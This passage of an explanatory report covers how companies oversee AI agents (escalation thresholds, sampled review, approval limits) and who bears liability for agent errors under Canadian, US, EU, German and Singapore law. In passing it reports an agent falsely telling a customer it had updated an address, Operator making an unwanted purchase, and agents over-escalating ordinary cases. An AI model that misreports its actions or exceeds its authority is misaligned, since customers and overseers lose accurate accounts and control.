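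The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate, and *Act or Escalate?* reports that models are miscalibrated and inconsistent. Whether they overestimate or underestimate their accuracy depends on the model and the subject. An agent that reports 97% confidence in a refund but is right only 85% of the time will act, at an expected cost of $12 per case, when a human check would have cost $4. An agent that reports 90% confidence but is right 99% of the time will escalate, spending $4 of someone's time to avoid an expected loss of 80 cents.

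A company can correct for consistent overconfidence by setting a stricter threshold, but it can do little about poor discrimination, where the agent's confidence is no lower on the cases it gets wrong. Suppose an agent would get 100 of 10,000 cases wrong, and it passes the 2,000 with the lowest confidence scores to staff. If those scores predict errors no better than chance, as was roughly true of most agents in Princeton's airline tests, staff receive only about 20 of the errors, along with 1,980 cases the agent would have handled correctly.

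An agent that escalates too much also wears out its reviewers, who learn that most of the cases are fine. Doctors thought nearly a third of escalations in Utah were overly cautious. If an agent escalates too little, its errors go straight to customers, and the company may take the low number of escalations as a sign of success.

Some agents do better at recognising which cases need a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent, developed with a fraud-prevention team, that sorts requests in a regulated field. In testing, more than 90% of its handovers were necessary, and it handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed a person. If 500 customers a day needed a person, it could still miss up to 50, some of whom might be fraud victims.

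The timing of human intervention also matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where software passed a chat to a person when it detected frustration or doubt. This was often too late, and these chats were longer and the service worse. When staff stepped in on their own initiative before the software flagged a chat, they could resolve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood. Late handover may not explain the whole difference, because difficult requests may cause both frustration and poor results. But customers who have to get angry before reaching a person have already had bad service, which is a good reason to offer them the choice of a person from the start.

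### What companies do in practice

Companies mostly limit how many steps their agents take before a person intervenes. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people responsible for 86 agents in live or pilot use. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. When asked how they evaluated their agents, 74% mentioned human checking and 52% a second AI model acting as a judge.

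The teams also limited what the agent could do. Some agents could only read information and propose an action for an engineer to carry out. Others followed a fixed sequence of steps. One healthcare agent, for example, prepares requests for insurance approval by checking the patient's coverage, then the medical need, then the risks. Agents that deal with customers often need a person's approval at critical steps. About half the agents surveyed served the company's own employees, who can spot a mistake more easily and usually suffer less from it.

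Two of the teams combined escalation with sampling. A second model rates its confidence in each answer, and experts receive the low-rated answers plus a random sample of the high-rated ones. Without the random sample, the teams would have no way to find wrong answers that the second model rated highly.

Pan and colleagues recruited many of their respondents through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and they caution against treating the percentages as estimates for all companies. They finished collecting data in November 2025, before much more capable models arrived.

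Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives slightly newer figures from about a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, but Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. If that share held for a shop, requiring approval for every irreversible action would interrupt its staff 80 times in 10,000 actions. The share is probably higher in customer service, since Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible and nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering.

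In the same study, new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It argues that rules requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

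The evidence on approval fatigue supports part of that argument. But Anthropic sells these agents and benefits from fewer restrictions. Its evidence also comes mostly from programming, where people can test the result and usually undo it, whereas a bank employee who interrupts an agent just after it sends a payment is too late to stop the payment.

### A higher standard for agents that work alone

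Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more freely an agent acts, the more reliable it has to be. They point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before using it, whereas a customer-service agent's action is often final. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before moving from a pilot to full use.

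The principle is sound, but its value depends on how good the reviewer is. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% of errors with the conventional prompt. If a reviewer does the same for an agent that is right 90% of the time, the two together get 94.5% right, which still leaves more than one failure in 20. A company that relies on such a reviewer is running an agent that is close to autonomous, even if its procedures require human review.

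It also makes sense to set the standard separately for each kind of action. An agent could look up orders without checks, issue refunds under a cap with a person reviewing only a sample, and need approval for larger refunds. Once a company had enough evidence on one action, it could relax the checks on that action without relaxing the others.

Busy companies can collect that evidence much faster than small pilots. To rule out a serious error rate above 0.01%, a shop with 10,000 small refunds a day would need to check every refund for three days, provided its reviewers missed nothing. Those 30,000 checks would take about 275 hours at 33 seconds each. A prescription pilot with a few hundred patients can't produce 30,000 cases in any reasonable time, so either its doctors would have to keep approving renewals for much longer or the state would have to accept far weaker evidence about a more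 dangerous action.

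## Who answers when an agent gets it wrong

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved passengers. Its chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused because it doesn't reduce fares after the trip.

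The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the decision, the airline pointed out that the chatbot's message had linked to a page with the correct rule. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's summary, though people often quote it as the airline's own argument.

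Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer and lost money as a result. The airline couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. He made two C$10 addition errors in the airline's favour, so by his own method the damages should have been C$670.88.

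Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision doesn't show whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. As a small-claims decision, it doesn't bind other courts either.

### From a wrong statement to a wrong action

If a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes, it is presumably also responsible for what its agent does. A claim about an action can even be simpler, since Moffatt had to show reliance on the chatbot's answer, while a customer whose order an agent wrongly cancels only has to show that the goods never came.

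Proving what happened may be harder. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but a customer can't see an agent's tool calls. In one of the simulated phone calls, the agent told a customer that it had updated an address when it had done nothing, which only the company's log would show.

When an agent's mistake favours the customer, the question is whether the company must honour the deal. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that an AI agent should be able to bind a company to a contract if a human representative can. But a company can usually escape a deal if the other side knew, or should have known, that the company's representative had no authority to make it. A shopper who accepts an ordinary-looking discount therefore has a better claim than one who talks an agent into giving away a tungsten cube.

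German courts have since taken a similar view of chatbots and AI-written text. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot booked appointments and answered questions. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) says the bot had credited the clinic's two managing directors with specialist titles they didn't hold. The court ordered the clinic to stop but allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In June, another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and, according to Schneier, rejected the defence that users can check the facts.

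Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and shops for them. A lower court blocked the assistant in March 2026 because Amazon hadn't authorised it, whatever the customers had agreed to, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). A US appeals court lifted the block on 4 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court considered the user, not the AI tool, to be the one who "accesses" the site under the federal anti-hacking law.

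The August ruling doesn't decide who pays when an assistant buys the wrong thing. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described liability for harm to consumers as "wide open" in June, and the ruling leaves most of it unsettled. But if other courts also treat an agent as its user's tool, a shop will find it easier to hold the user to a purchase.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

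When a thief uses their card, American customers who tell their bank in time typically lose no more than $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). These limits apply only to unauthorised payments, and a payment made by the customer's own agent may not count as unauthorised.

Regulation E governs debit card payments and bank transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that if a customer gives an agent credentials to make payments, the law presumes that the customer authorised those payments, even if the agent goes beyond what the customer wanted. The bank is responsible only if it broke its own security procedures or had received notice that the customer had withdrawn the agent's permission. CBA, an association of American banks, likewise warns that customers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

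Under Regulation Z, a credit card payment is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the customer's conduct made it look as though the agent was allowed to act. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a Goodwin article reprinted on Mondaq, notes that apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But customers can still dispute a purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed.

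| What went wrong | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card details | Bank bears most of the loss | Card issuer bears most of the loss |
| The customer's agent bought something the customer didn't want | Probably the customer | Probably the customer |
| The agent paid after the customer had told the bank to stop it | Bank | Probably the card issuer |
| The goods never arrived | Customer has to pursue the seller, or use the card network's own rules | Customer can dispute the charge, and the seller usually pays |

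Fowler's egg order shows how little these rules can help. He had supplied the Instacart login himself, and Instacart delivered what Operator had ordered. Even if the purchase counted as unauthorised, the law would let the card issuer hold him liable for up to $50, so he could still owe the whole $31.43 bill, although many issuers waive this liability.

He might have had a better claim against OpenAI, which admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. Goodwin sees the real risk in disputes between users and the companies that provide such agents, because the law on them is much less settled than the law on disputes with banks. The outcome may depend on the provider's terms of service and on what the user told the agent to do.

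*New Reg E Liability* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that banks may still end up unwittingly insuring agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also makes them responsible for an "incorrect" transfer. Calling a transfer incorrect seems implausible if the bank sent the right amount to the right shop and only the goods were wrong. It is more plausible for a double payment, such as the one Muse nearly caused by booking the same hotel stay twice.

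Merchants can also lose money. Davis Wright Tremaine expects disappointed customers to return goods or ask their card issuer to reverse the charge, which can leave the merchant without the money or the goods. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling such disputes, advises merchants to flag every order from an agent and keep a signed record of the customer's consent. A payment mandate could provide that record.

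Under British and EU law, a bank must refund a payment the customer didn't consent to, although the customer may have to bear the first £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU if somebody misused a card or login. The bank can't prove consent just by showing that somebody used the right password. But customers bear the full loss if they were grossly negligent with their security details. A bank might argue that giving an agent a password was grossly negligent, and the customer might reply that the agent came from a well-known company and asked for it.

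Most online payments in Britain and the EU also require a two-part check, such as a phone and a fingerprint, tied to a particular amount and payee. This makes surprise purchases less likely, but a customer who approves the wrong basket has clearly consented to the payment. According to Chargeflow, no law in force in the US, the EU or Britain as of November 2026 was written for purchases by agents.

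### What supervisors expect of banks and brokers

Customers are in a much better position when the bank's own agent makes the mistake. If the agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, that is clearly an incorrect transfer, and Regulation E requires the bank to correct it. The bank can't blame the customer for trusting an agent that the bank chose and ran.

Supervisors also want to know whether the firm had the agent under control. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual report of 9 December 2025. It mainly reminded firms that their existing duties still apply, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). A broker must already supervise its business under written procedures and keep records. If its agent sells the wrong shares, the broker has to correct the trade and may also have to show that its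 procedures were reasonable.

DLA Piper (2025) reads FINRA's report as expecting at least some human oversight, or adapted quality checks, before a firm can call its procedures reasonable. FINRA is more tentative about agents, saying that they may raise new supervision problems and listing steps that firms "may want to consider". Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further and concludes that a firm's duties to supervise and keep records change materially once its AI can act.

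The stronger reading makes practical sense because a supervisor can review a chatbot's answer by reading it, but to review an agent's trade, the firm needs to know what the agent looked up, which rule it applied and who, if anyone, approved the order. However, FINRA hasn't set a minimum accuracy or said which actions a person must approve. In January 2026 it was still asking brokers how they used agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

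### When a health agent errs

Three bodies of law apply to an agent in healthcare. Licensing rules determine who may make a medical decision, malpractice law determines who compensates an injured patient, and medical-device rules determine which software a regulator must check before it goes on sale.

Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah because of licensing rules. Agents have spread faster in tasks like booking appointments and reminding patients about tests, partly because these don't need a medical licence.

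To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that a clinician's care fell below the standard of a competent colleague and caused an injury. If a doctor approved the agent's renewal for the patient on metformin whose kidneys had weakened without her knowing, a court could ask whether a competent doctor would have wanted a recent kidney test first. The agent's recommendation would not be a sufficient defense on its own.

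This makes the reviewing doctor a convenient person to blame. A company can advertise that a doctor checks everything, give that doctor a few seconds per case, and leave the doctor responsible when an error gets through. The experiments on human review suggest that many errors would get through.

If no doctor was involved, the patient would have to sue the clinic or the agent's maker. She could argue that the company was negligent or that the software was a defective product, but American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. It is unclear whether courts would compare the agent with a competent doctor or with other software. The company's terms of service may also limit its liability, as Doctronic's did.

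The Hamm ruling doesn't settle any of this. A consumer association brought that case over false titles, and the court didn't have to decide whether an injured patient should get compensation.

In the United States, software meant to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device. The law exempts administrative software, such as a scheduling system, and some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the reasons for its advice themselves. WellSpan's agent therefore probably isn't a device when it books an appointment. An agent that renews prescriptions without a doctor fits neither exemption well, but the FDA can choose not to enforce the rules and has signalled that it won't intervene in Utah.

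A new EU product liability law will give patients a clearer route to compensation because it treats software as a product. The law applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. It could therefore help a patient harmed by a wrong renewal, but not a shopper who got a refund for the wrong water bottle.

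### What the EU AI Act requires now

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that make or use AI, but doesn't determine who compensates a customer. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing people's loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Most agents in shops and call centres aren't in that group. An agent that replaces a lost bank card normally wouldn't be, but one that assesses whether a customer can afford a higher credit limit probably would.

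Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an EU law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* says the delay is meant to allow time for technical standards and other support.

| Duty | Applies from | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
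| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess loan applications | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk duties for AI in products covered by EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 | No |

The original AI Act put many medical devices in the last group. So a maker of health agents may have until August 2028 to meet the act's high-risk duties, though the EU's medical device rules already apply.

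Once the high-risk duties apply, a maker will have to design its system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it. Those people must also be aware that people tend to trust automated systems too much. A bank that uses the system will have to assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to intervene. It will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

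The act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so sampled review could be enough if the staff can really intervene. Until December 2027, a bank can use a loan agent without meeting these duties. Under existing EU data protection law, someone refused a loan by a fully automated system can usually ask for a person to review the decision.

### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore launched guidance specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Singapore published a revised version in May, after more than 60 companies sent comments. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

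IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, asks a company to judge an agent's risk before deploying it, partly by whether the agent can change records and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The company should then:

- give the agent its own identity, tied to a person or department that is accountable for it
- give it only the tools it needs, and no more authority than the person it acts for
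- block forbidden actions in software instead of merely telling the agent not to take them
- require a person's approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions
- keep logs that nobody can delete, and set up a way to report failures
- tell customers what the agent may do and whom they can contact if it goes wrong.

A shop that followed this advice could trace a wrong refund to a particular agent, see which order the agent had read and identify the department responsible. The framework also recommends refusing an action when nobody is available to approve it. To detect careless reviewers, companies should record how quickly staff respond and how often they reject requests.

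Some of the companies it describes already work this way. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, alone, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%. The agent may not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

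Bank of Singapore is more cautious. Its agents read tax papers and company reports and draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from, but staff check the draft and make every decision. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, lets an agent run its payroll, but the head of human resources first caps the total payment, and hardware blocks anything above the cap. The framework doesn't report how often these agents make mistakes, so its examples show what a company can do but not how well it works.

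The framework suggests telling customers to double-check everything an agent tells them, but Air Canada relied on a similar argument and lost, as did Google in Germany. Such a warning may prevent some harm, but a company would be unwise to count on it as a defence. It is even less useful when an agent acts for a customer, who often can't check a refund or a booking until the agent has made it.

### Do agents need rules of their own?

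Schneier argues that the law should rely on existing duties and treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If companies could escape liability by replacing an employee with an AI, they would have a reason to do so even when the AI did worse work. The rule requires no new technical definitions, and Rivers was able to decide Moffatt's case under ordinary negligence law.

It works best when a company deploys an agent to serve its customers. With a shopping agent, the deployer is less clear, because OpenAI built and ran Operator but Fowler gave it the task. Schneier himself asks whether Visa will take responsibility when an AI makes a purchase the customer doesn't want.

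Liability also depends on customers noticing a mistake and thinking it worth pursuing. Webber and Newkirk (2026), in *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers*, point out that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent checks. Moffatt noticed the mistake and had a screenshot, but still waited 15 months for C$812.

Suppose an agent overcharges 1,000 customers by $20 each, and 50 of them get their money back. The company refunds $1,000 and keeps $19,000. It has little financial reason to spend $5,000 on a better agent, even though this would save its customers $20,000. Rules on logs and incident reports could change that by letting a regulator find the other 950 customers. The reports would also help other companies using the same model avoid the mistake.

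Opponents of special rules worry that they will be rigid or differ from country to country. A group that includes Meta has proposed that the payments industry write its own framework first, to "get ahead of fragmented or rigid regulatory intervention", as FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* puts it. Meta sells a shopping agent and would benefit from lighter rules, but the worry is reasonable. Singapore revised its guidance after four months, and a legislature could rarely change a law that quickly. A law requiring a person to approve every payment might also lead to thousands of hasty approvals that correct few mistakes.

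That is a better argument against detailed rules on approval than against rules on records. A log costs little, remains useful as models improve, and makes existing liability easier to enforce because it shows what the agent did. Incident reports take more work, so it makes sense to start with payments and medical decisions, where mistakes can do the most harm. Limits on what an agent may do are harder to write into law, because a sensible cap on refunds for a grocer would be useless to a jeweller. A regulator could instead require each company to set its own limits, enforce them in software and show that they work.
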